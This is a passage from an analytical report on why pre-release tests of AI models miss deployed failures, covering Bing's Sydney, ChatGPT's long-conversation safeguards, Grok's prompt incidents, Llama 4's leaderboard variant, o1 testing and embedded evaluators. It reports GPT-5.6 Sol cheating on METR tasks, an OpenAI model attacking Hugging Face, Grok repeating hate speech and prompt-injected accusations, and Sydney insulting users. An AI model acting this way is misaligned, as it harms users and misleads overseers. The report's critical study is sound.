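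The 1% figure also understates the share of Bing's use that was at risk, because long conversations contain more replies. If the long conversations averaged 40 turns and all the others averaged 3, the long ones would contain about 12% of Bing's replies.

The limit kept users from reaching turn 40, so Microsoft didn't need to know how Bing behaved there. But users objected, and the company soon began to relax it. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes Microsoft's announcement of 6 turns per session and 60 per day. According to Digital Trends (2023), the daily limit rose to 100 on February 24, and on March 8 Microsoft allowed 10 turns per session and 120 per day.

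Even the March limit was below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Microsoft raised the limit in small steps, like a staged rollout that allows longer conversations instead of adding customers. At each step it could examine conversations slightly longer than those it already understood. But a turn limit doesn't stop a user who can provoke the model within five turns, and complaints from before the launch suggest that some users could do so quite easily.

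### The complaints from India

Microsoft had tested a chatbot called Sydney with the public before launching Bing Chat in 2023. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. After the launch, people found complaints from that trial on Microsoft's support forum.

The available evidence supports the reports. Simon Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, linked to a thread dated November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and later to an archived copy. The user who started it, whom Fortune (2023) names as Gupta, wrote that Sydney "became rude" after being compared to a robot named Sofia. Bloomberg (2023) quotes a post in which the chatbot called a user "either desperate or delusional", and Semafor quotes another in which it told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft did not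 deny that the exchanges had happened, and said that what it learned from the earlier testing had helped inform the new preview.

The people who needed this lesson evidently hadn't learned it. A customer service representative on the forum asked whether the complaint was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. Semafor reports that he later conceded the team had overlooked some in its analysis.

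A few forum posts are enough to show that a fault can occur, though not how often, and Gupta had also described what triggered it. In an afternoon, a tester could have repeated the exchange on the version Microsoft was about to launch, both at the start of a session and after 20 turns.

Sources disagree about which model the Indian users were talking to, which affects how directly the complaints applied to the February product. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests in India used an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had also heard that a safety board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had not approved the tests, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of them from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. In the same article, which the NZ Herald republished, Microsoft's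 Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but testimony in 2026 contradicted him.

Microsoft had seen nearly the same system misbehave in public three months before the launch if an early GPT-4 was involved. If the model was older, the complaints were only a reason to check whether its replacement also misbehaved. Kokotajlo's account of the safety board is second-hand, but if it is right, some people at the two companies knew about the problem while Parakhin did not.

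Labs usually lack evidence from real users before a launch. Microsoft had some, because users had complained publicly on its own website, but its executive assumed there were no complaints because his team's analysis showed none. A trial is useful only if someone reads what users write and can report it to the people who decide on the release.

### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

On August 26, 2025, two and a half years after Bing's launch, OpenAI acknowledged a more serious problem with long conversations in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most*, which it published that day, referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. That week, news organisations were reporting on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, who allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI's general statement about long conversations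 does not prove that allegation or establish what happened in Adam's conversations.

The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards, such as directing people to crisis helplines, work best in "common, short exchanges". The spokesperson said they can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*).

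"Degrade" is a slightly misleading word, because the model's weights don't change during a conversation. The input has probably become unlike the ones on which OpenAI trained and tested the safe behaviour. If so, a model can do very well on a test of single messages about suicide and still respond badly to the same message late in a long conversation.

OpenAI said it had learned about this "over time", which suggests it learned at least partly from live use. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes it harder to keep safeguards consistent, because even a new conversation may begin with some history.

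A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI outlined its plans for the next 120 days. It promised parental controls within a month and said it would start sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It was also working to keep safeguards reliable within and across long conversations, and to recognise warning signs such as a user feeling invincible after going without sleep.

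OpenAI now sends some conversations to another model partway through, which changes the configuration. To predict what a distressed user will get, it has to test how each model responds and also whether, and how soon, the system detects the distress. Tests that send prompts directly to one model can't measure that detection.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. The meaning of that number depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations go well, one in 20 contains a failure. If 95% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 92% chance of containing at least one bad one. Real failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower the 92% figure, but a user in one of those conversations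 would get several bad replies in a row.

OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The updates it describes are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that builds gradually through subtle or changing cues. A tester who scores each message separately would have the same difficulty as the model, because no single message may look alarming. Failure rates for the first, twentieth and hundredth reply, each scored in the context of the whole conversation, would show outsiders much more clearly than a single average whether the safeguards still weaken as conversations get longer.

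## Grok on X in 2025: changes made to the live system after the model was tested

An operator can change a model's input for every user at once by editing the system prompt or the code around it. This happened twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, Grok's account on the social network X answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In July, it praised Hitler. xAI traced both incidents to instructions that had reached the live bot after the company tested the model.

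### How the bot on X differs from the app and the API

People can talk to Grok privately in an app, and businesses can build on it through an API. On X, a user tags @grok in a post and the bot replies in the same public thread. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million such requests in the last week of August 2025. Over three months, the bot answered about 62% of requests.

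The bot has its own system prompt, which xAI lists on GitHub alongside the one for its chat assistant. Businesses can get a version called "Unprompted Grok", which lacks the editorial instructions that xAI gives the public version, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

The bot's input also includes other people's posts in the thread. Mei and colleagues found that users often ask it to check facts or settle disputes, and that fact-checking is more common deep in a thread, where the input may contain a long quarrel between strangers. An instruction to match the tone of the conversation is fairly harmless in a private chat with a polite user, but risky in a thread where someone has posted slurs.

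Grok's replies on X are public, so one bad answer can spread widely, although half of the replies Mei and colleagues checked had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. A reply can also appear later in web search results and become input to another chatbot.

### May 2025: an unauthorised change to the prompt

According to an xAI statement that Gizmodo quoted, someone changed the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. When a user asked the bot to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it instead discussed white genocide and an anti-apartheid song.

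xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. It didn't identify the person or publish the instruction. It reversed the change but gave no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the off-topic replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.

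xAI already knew that an employee could do this. In February, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a recent hire from OpenAI, said the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and concluded that "the system is working as it should", Fortune (2025) reported. He also said the employee hadn't asked anyone at the company for confirmation. That should have worried xAI more than it apparently did, because the safeguard that worked in February was the public reading the prompt after the change was live.

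A test of the public bot would easily have exposed the May fault, since a question about baseball was enough to trigger it. But someone who bypasses a review would probably bypass a voluntary test too, so the test would have to run automatically whenever the live prompt changed.

IT-Online reported that after the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. xAI also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and constant monitoring by staff to catch what its automated systems missed.

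### July 2025: old instructions return

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the next few days, the company published new instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025).

By July 8 Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in Texas floods.

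Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". The Decoder reported that observers had also seen antisemitic replies that no user had clearly prompted, so his explanation was at best partial. On July 12, xAI gave a fuller explanation, saying that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, which runs before the model receives its input. The update restored instructions that xAI had meant to retire and added them to the model's input.

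xAI noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. The instructions were therefore live for about 16 hours, including at least three after staff had seen the problem. At the volume that Mei and colleagues measured in late August, the bot would post about 420,000 replies in 16 hours. The July figure may have been lower, because xAI did not open the bot to all X users until August.

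xAI did not call this change unauthorised or attribute it to a particular employee. Nor did it explain where the old instructions came from. One clue is that they described the bot as "extremely skeptical", a phrase that also appears in the prompts xAI published in May, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The code may have contained part of an earlier prompt.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, the method Anthropic later used on Claude Code's system prompt. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three of the added instructions. The first told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

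xAI concluded that these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The second and third are the kind of thing a company might write for any social media bot. xAI did not publish the results of removing each line separately, so outsiders can't tell whether one did most of the damage or the lines were harmful only together.

The company deleted the added instructions and rewrote the surrounding system. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm the fault was gone. It also said it had added monitoring tools and new pre-release checks.

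### Why testing the model could not reveal the fault

xAI says it tests a new model in two stages before connecting it to the public bot. It first evaluates the model by itself. Then it connects the model to the @grok software and tests the whole system, with red-teaming, the bot's own prompt and tools, and a range of personas like those found on X. The second stage resembles public use quite closely. But it describes the system only as it was on the day of the test.

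On July 8, the model's input was roughly

system prompt + old instructions + posts in the thread + user's request

A tester who sends prompts straight to the model never runs the code that added the old instructions. A test of the complete bot on July 6 would also have missed the fault, because the update had not yet happened.

xAI would have had to test again after the update, and the choice of threads would have mattered. Suppose that one thread in 500 contains hateful posts, and that the old instructions made the bot echo them 30% of the time. A test on 200 random threads would have only about an 11% chance of producing a hateful reply, while a test on 20 hateful threads would almost certainly produce one. Across 420,000 live replies, the same rates would produce about 250. As with the resumed sessions in the earlier example, most of the harm requires both the changed configuration and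 a particular kind of use.

An easier check, which doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, would be for the company to save the complete text that its software sends to the model for a few fixed threads, and compare it before and after every update. This would have shown the eleven unexpected instructions in July and the new political one in May. It would not help with a change that a company intends but misjudges, such as the length limits that Anthropic tested for weeks before adding them to Claude Code.

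### How much the model contributed

xAI said the July fault was independent of the language model underneath the bot. It had decent evidence that the added instructions were the trigger: the trouble began after the update, its ablations pointed to particular lines, and no other service that used Grok was affected. This doesn't show that another model would have responded to the same lines in the same way.

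Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. He argued that even if the prompt unlocked the behaviour, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to safety. PolitiFact likewise concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role.

To settle this, someone would have to give the July instructions and the same hateful threads to Grok and to several rival models. If only Grok praised Hitler, the fault would have come from the instructions combined with something about Grok's weights. xAI reported no such comparison, and Bicking offered no test to support his claim about other models.

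In a related experiment, The New York Times used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions under successive prompts xAI had published. By July 11, the changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Changing the prompt alone can therefore shift a model's answers substantially, and not always in the direction the company seems to want.

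That supports xAI's general point, but a changed opinion on economic policy is a much smaller change in behavior than praising Hitler. The Times also could not have recreated the July 8 bot from the published prompts, because they did not include the instructions xAI blamed.

The Decoder's account of the experiment attributes the Hitler posts to the published "politically incorrect" instruction. xAI blamed three other instructions, though this one was live at the same time and may have made them more harmful. xAI removed it after the incident and restored similar wording on July 15. The sources describe no repeat of the July 8 outbreak after that, which is modest evidence that the published instruction wasn't enough on its own to cause it.

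*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examines the bot's ordinary behaviour, using about 1.1 million posts from threads involving it between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of the bot's replies as toxic, or 0.09%, most often for obscenity. Annotators who read these replies found that users had usually asked the bot to adopt a persona, or had been hostile and gotten the same tone back. This supports the critics, because the bot seems to have had some tendency to copy hostility even without the July instructions. The low rate also gives xAI some support, since it suggests that the instructions made this tendency much worse.

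But the dataset is a poor record of July 8, when Grok posted openly antisemitic remarks. It includes conversations from that day, yet the software detected no "identity attacks". Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before the team could collect them. They also sampled at most 300 conversations in each six-hour window, and fewer in July, so the 16 hours of the incident account for less than 1% of their threads.

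On balance, xAI was right about the trigger but overstated its case if it meant that the weights contributed nothing. A few days later, it accepted that a different fault lay partly in a model: the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompt and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

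### Whether the remedies worked

xAI had been publishing its prompts for almost two months when the July incident happened, and this did not help anyone identify the cause. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the published history. He had earlier guessed that the published "politically incorrect" instruction was the root of the problem, as did many others.

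Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Even automatic updates might not have been enough in July, if they copied only the prompt file and left out the text that other code added. Readers would need to see the complete instructions the model receives.

Publication was still useful, since the Times could not have run its experiment without it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, and found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their most advanced systems. xAI seems to have stopped publishing them soon afterwards. In September 2026 its GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the last update to the prompts was on November 18, 2025. xAI had changed its prompts several times in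 July 2025, so it is hard to believe that it left them alone for those ten months.

The promised monitoring did not prevent a 16-hour incident in July. Stricter review of prompt changes may have worked better, because xAI did not blame any of the later failures described here on an unauthorised edit. But restricting who may edit the prompt does not affect old instructions hidden in other code.

The July posts also caused a problem in another product, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. No test before July 8 could have included those search results, because they did not exist yet.

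In November 2025, Grok made absurd claims that Musk was better than other people at all sorts of activities. PC Gamer reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". The November 2026 paper *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* examines a more serious problem, people using the bot to make sexual images of others without their consent. Neither case is known to have involved an accidental change to the prompt, so the 2025 remedies were not designed to prevent either one.

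An incident in August 2026 was closer to the one in July. Users got the bot to accuse Musk falsely of a crime and call for his assassination by putting inflammatory text in their X profiles for it to repeat, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). (Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model reads so that it follows them.) The explanation that the profile text caused the replies came from the bot, and chatbots' explanations of their own faults are unreliable. But if that explanation is correct, replaying the threads from July would not have caught the problem, because the hostile text was in the profiles. To find it before users did, xAI would have had to put hostile text into each kind of content the bot reads, including profiles, and check the replies.

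## Llama 4, o1 and election questions: results for a version the public did not get

xAI changed Grok after testing it. A lab can also test one version of a model, publish the result and give customers a different version. The result may be accurate and still describe something that customers can't use.

In April 2025, Meta published a leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 that the public did not get. The year before, researchers had tested the models behind popular chatbots on election questions, and Meta's spokesman had dismissed the findings because the public used a different setup. OpenAI faced related criticism in December 2024 for running safety tests on an earlier version of o1 than the one it released.

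The earlier formula for splitting the gap between internal and public failure rates assumes that the model has the same weights in both settings. If the weights also differ, the formula needs a third term for the change in model.

### Maverick in second place and in 32nd

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

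When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, it advertised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and reported that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison, who quotes the launch text in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first attributed the ranking to the released model, then added a correction after noticing the word "experimental". He is a programmer who writes about new models for a living, so many other people probably misread the sentence too.

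LMArena responded on April 8 by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and to tighten its policies. A few days later the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

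Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered the model under a name ending in "Experimental". But the launch text supported a claim about the released model's price and performance with the score of a different version, which developers could not buy or download.

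The two rankings are close to a controlled comparison, because the same website collected both sets of votes within a few weeks, from much the same visitors. Almost all of the gap must therefore come from the model and any system prompt Meta supplied, rather than from differences in usage. Meta has not said exactly how it made the experimental version.

Thirty places is still an imprecise measure of the difference, because a small drop in rating moves a model down many places when many models have similar ratings. The votes also measure which answers people like, and the people who tested GPT-4o's flattering update liked that too. A developer who wanted short, correct code might have found the released Maverick just as good as the experimental one, or better, but could not have learned this from the score of 1417.

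LMArena could test the public version without Meta's help because the weights were public, and that testing exposed the problem within days. When a lab keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders have to trust the lab's claim that they are using the same version that was scored.

### Choosing the best of 27

Meta had tested many other versions of its models on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study based on a sample of LMArena's contests, found that companies could test several private models at once without having to release them or reveal whose they were. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 during the study period. Meta's total was 43, including those on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The study describes even these numbers as conservative. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta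 and Google and submitted four private versions in the same period, but the counts come from the contests themselves.

Private tests on LMArena are a reasonable way for a company to find out what people prefer, but running many and publishing only the best score inflates the result. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each rating by about 10 points (one standard error), the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That corresponds to only about 3 percentage points in expected win rate in a single matchup, but it could move a model up several places where scores are close together.

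Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove this kind of error, but the company would still have picked, from 27 versions, the one that LMArena's visitors like most. That version's score is a fair forecast of how the same visitors will vote on it. If the company releases a different version, the forecast is for the wrong model, no matter how many votes it is based on. The study's counts don't show how much the 27 versions differed or how Meta chose between them.

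### OpenAI's tests of an earlier o1

During training, a lab saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A later checkpoint can behave differently from an earlier one, so a safety test on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in December 2024 with a safety document called a system card. At the time, OpenAI rated each model's dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, as low, medium, high or critical. The rule printed with the card allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that were rated medium or below with safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2024), so the tests behind these ratings helped decide whether the public got o1.

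In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported running the dangerous-capability tests and external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint, and several of its other safety tests on the released version. OpenAI said the released version was better at following instructions and producing the requested format but came from the same base model, and it judged that the earlier results still applied.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz argued that the system card's data reflected neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, a setting that spends more computation on each question. He accused OpenAI of communicating badly, providing the wrong information and perhaps failing to test the model it had released. He also thought o1's scores on many dangerous-capability tests were too low to be credible. His title goes too far, since some tests did use the release version, but the criticism is fair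 for the tests that mattered most to the decision to deploy.

OpenAI's argument that the changes were small is plausible for tests of knowledge, such as virology, because better formatting doesn't add knowledge. It is much less convincing for tests in which the model works as an agent, because a badly formatted command can end the attempt. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and each step has a 3% chance of a fatal formatting mistake. The model completes all 20 steps without one 54% of the time. If further training cuts the chance to 1%, that figure rises to 82%, so the success rate increases by half with no gain in knowledge. OpenAI could have checked for this by repeating a sample of the agent tests on the released model.

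Mowshowitz's complaint about the low scores is separate from the question of which version OpenAI tested. If OpenAI's testers failed to draw out what o1 could do, for instance by giving it poor tools, the released version would also have scored misleadingly low.

Nobody has shown that the released o1 had a dangerous capability that the near-final checkpoint lacked, so the dispute is about missing evidence. An OpenAI engineer who posts on X as roon blamed the speed of progress, which meant the company had to write such documents more often. That explanation is believable but worrying, because a lab that releases models faster has less time to repeat its tests on the final version and more versions to tell apart.

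OpenAI has since been more explicit about versions. In 2025 it said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and referred readers to o3's safety document. That means the two share the same weights, but it leaves open how much more o3-pro can do with more computation. OpenAI took more care with GPT-5, whose pro setting runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. It treated safety results for the ordinary reasoning model as a good proxy for the pro setting, but tested the pro setting separately on biology, because extra computation can raise scores and the ordinary model was already close to the threshold for high capability. Labs should rely less on results from a neighbouring version when those results are close to a threshold.

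Outside evaluators now also state which version of a model they tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI had given it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning and instructions for setting up Codex. Readers of that report don't have to work out which weights the evaluators used, as readers of the o1 card did.

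Even so, METR could not give a reliable result. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and about 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it discarded them. METR believes that the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks. To interpret the number, a reader therefore needs to know about the prompts, the task wording and how METR counted cheating, as well as the exact checkpoint.

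### Election answers through the API

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested five models on questions that voters might ask. Earlier work had often tested how easily someone could trick a model into producing something offensive, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*.

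*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports a test in which five AI models were each sent the same 26 election questions through an API. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. More than 40 election officials and other experts rated the 130 answers, judging about half of them inaccurate and 40% harmful. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers inaccurate, compared with 46% for Claude and more than 60% for each of the other three.

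GPT-4's mistakes could still be serious. Texas is one of 21 states that prohibit campaign clothing at polling places, but GPT-4 answered that a voter could wear a MAGA hat there and that state law did not forbid political apparel. Proof News notes that a Google search gives the correct answer.

With only 26 questions per model, the exact error rates are uncertain. GPT-4 got five wrong, which would put its true error rate anywhere from about 8% to 38% if the questions were a random sample, but the team chose them. The test is good evidence that these models often gave voters wrong information, though it doesn't reliably show how often an average voter would receive it.

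Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot. Meta also said that when it put the same questions to Meta AI, its consumer assistant, most of the answers directed people to official election sources.

Meta was right that the two configurations differed. A consumer chatbot may have a system prompt about elections, a web search tool, or a filter that answers voting questions with a link. A researcher who queries the model through an API may get none of these. If the model gets half of its answers wrong, but the consumer product sends users to an official website for 90% of all election questions, only 5% of questions lead to a wrong answer, and the API test overstates the consumer's risk tenfold.

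But "meaningless" was wrong, because the API has its own users. Companies, newspapers and local governments build products on it, and their customers don't get Meta AI's system prompt or filters. In the invented example, a business that passes questions straight to the model gives its customers wrong answers 50% of the time. The better Meta's consumer safeguards work, the more Meta AI differs from what that business receives, so good results for Meta AI become a worse guide to the answers the business's customers get.

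Roberts said developers who use the model should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. Even if a business follows a guide's advice to add safeguards, it has to test its own finished product to find out whether they work. Adding only a company name and a friendly tone to the system prompt would probably leave the error rate close to the one the experts found. Adding a search of official election websites might lower it a lot, or might introduce new errors if the search returned the wrong state's rules. The next section describes an experiment that used 60,112 test runs to measure such differences between direct API calls and scaffolds.

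Anthropic's reply was more useful. Alex Sanderford, who led its trust and safety work, said that Claude was not trained often enough to provide real-time information about particular elections and that language models sometimes invent facts. Anthropic planned to add a new intervention within weeks to give users accurate voting information. In effect, Anthropic was saying that the fault was in the model's weights and that it would use the configuration to cover it, so products without the intervention would still have the fault.

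Later tests of consumer products also found problems. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* describes testing five consumer products on election misinformation that others had already debunked; ChatGPT failed to debunk it. States United's *AI and Elections* tested a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI, using Google's both in a private browser session and through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. Neither product consistently directed voters to their state's official election website. These studies used other questions and later models, so they can't show how far the consumer safeguards of January 2024 reduced errors. They show that a company can't answer a bad API result just by saying its consumer product is different. It has to publish that product's results, with the questions and answers, so that others can repeat the test. Meta described its retest of Meta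 AI only in general terms.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses part of this problem. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should evaluate a model in conditions that match its expected use, including scaffolding and tools. To predict that use, they have to consider the products they plan to build with the model and how people already use similar models, if the new one could be used in the same way. They must also try to draw out the model's full capabilities, for instance by varying how much computation it can use, and to match what a realistic attacker could get from it.

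The code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, is binding. The act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document attempts to make them misbehave. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others have to find another adequate way to show it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

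The code would have made the most difference to the tests of o1, because it covers severe, large-scale risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, which OpenAI tested for on the near-final checkpoint. To match the expected use, OpenAI would have had reason to test o1 pro and to give the model good tools. The code's wording is less clear about checkpoints, so a lab could argue that a near-final one in the right scaffold is close enough.

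Misleading leaderboard scores are outside the code's purpose, though consumer protection law may apply to them. The code also doesn't cover most wrong answers about polling places, because ordinary factual mistakes are not among the severe risks it lists. A business that builds an election chatbot on someone else's model therefore can't assume the model's maker has tested it for that use, even if the maker has signed the code and follows it in full.

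### What outside evaluators may examine

Outsiders can test a public product, but they can't tell whether the lab's own results came from the same version unless the lab lets them see both versions. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow some of this access.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations.

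| Evaluator and lab | What it can examine | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
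| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The details of the agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire come from the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

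These evaluators mostly study models in training or in use inside the labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the incident earlier in the year in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This work is compatible with what the critics of the o1 card wanted, but neither kind of test can replace the other. People outside a lab need tests of the version they will use, and of earlier versions if those can harm them before release.

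The access could also help answer whether internal results predict public behaviour, because an evaluator who can run a released model and an internal one on the same tasks can measure the difference directly. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the six-week agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived users in 8% of test conversations and the released one in 2%, it could publish only the 2% figure. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can say whether redactions affected its conclusions, so readers should at least learn that information is missing.

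The evaluators are open about such limits. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its restrictions publicly as essential to its agreement. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. These restrictions make it harder to find out what differs between two versions. In several of the cases described earlier, the decisive detail was a staff-only experiment or an old workaround, which an evaluator might never think to ask about but might come across in a conversation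 between engineers. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

Redaction has already limited what outsiders can check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

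For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic does not use redactions to suppress unwelcome conclusions. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June had weaker formal protection, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the evaluation's conclusions.

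In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

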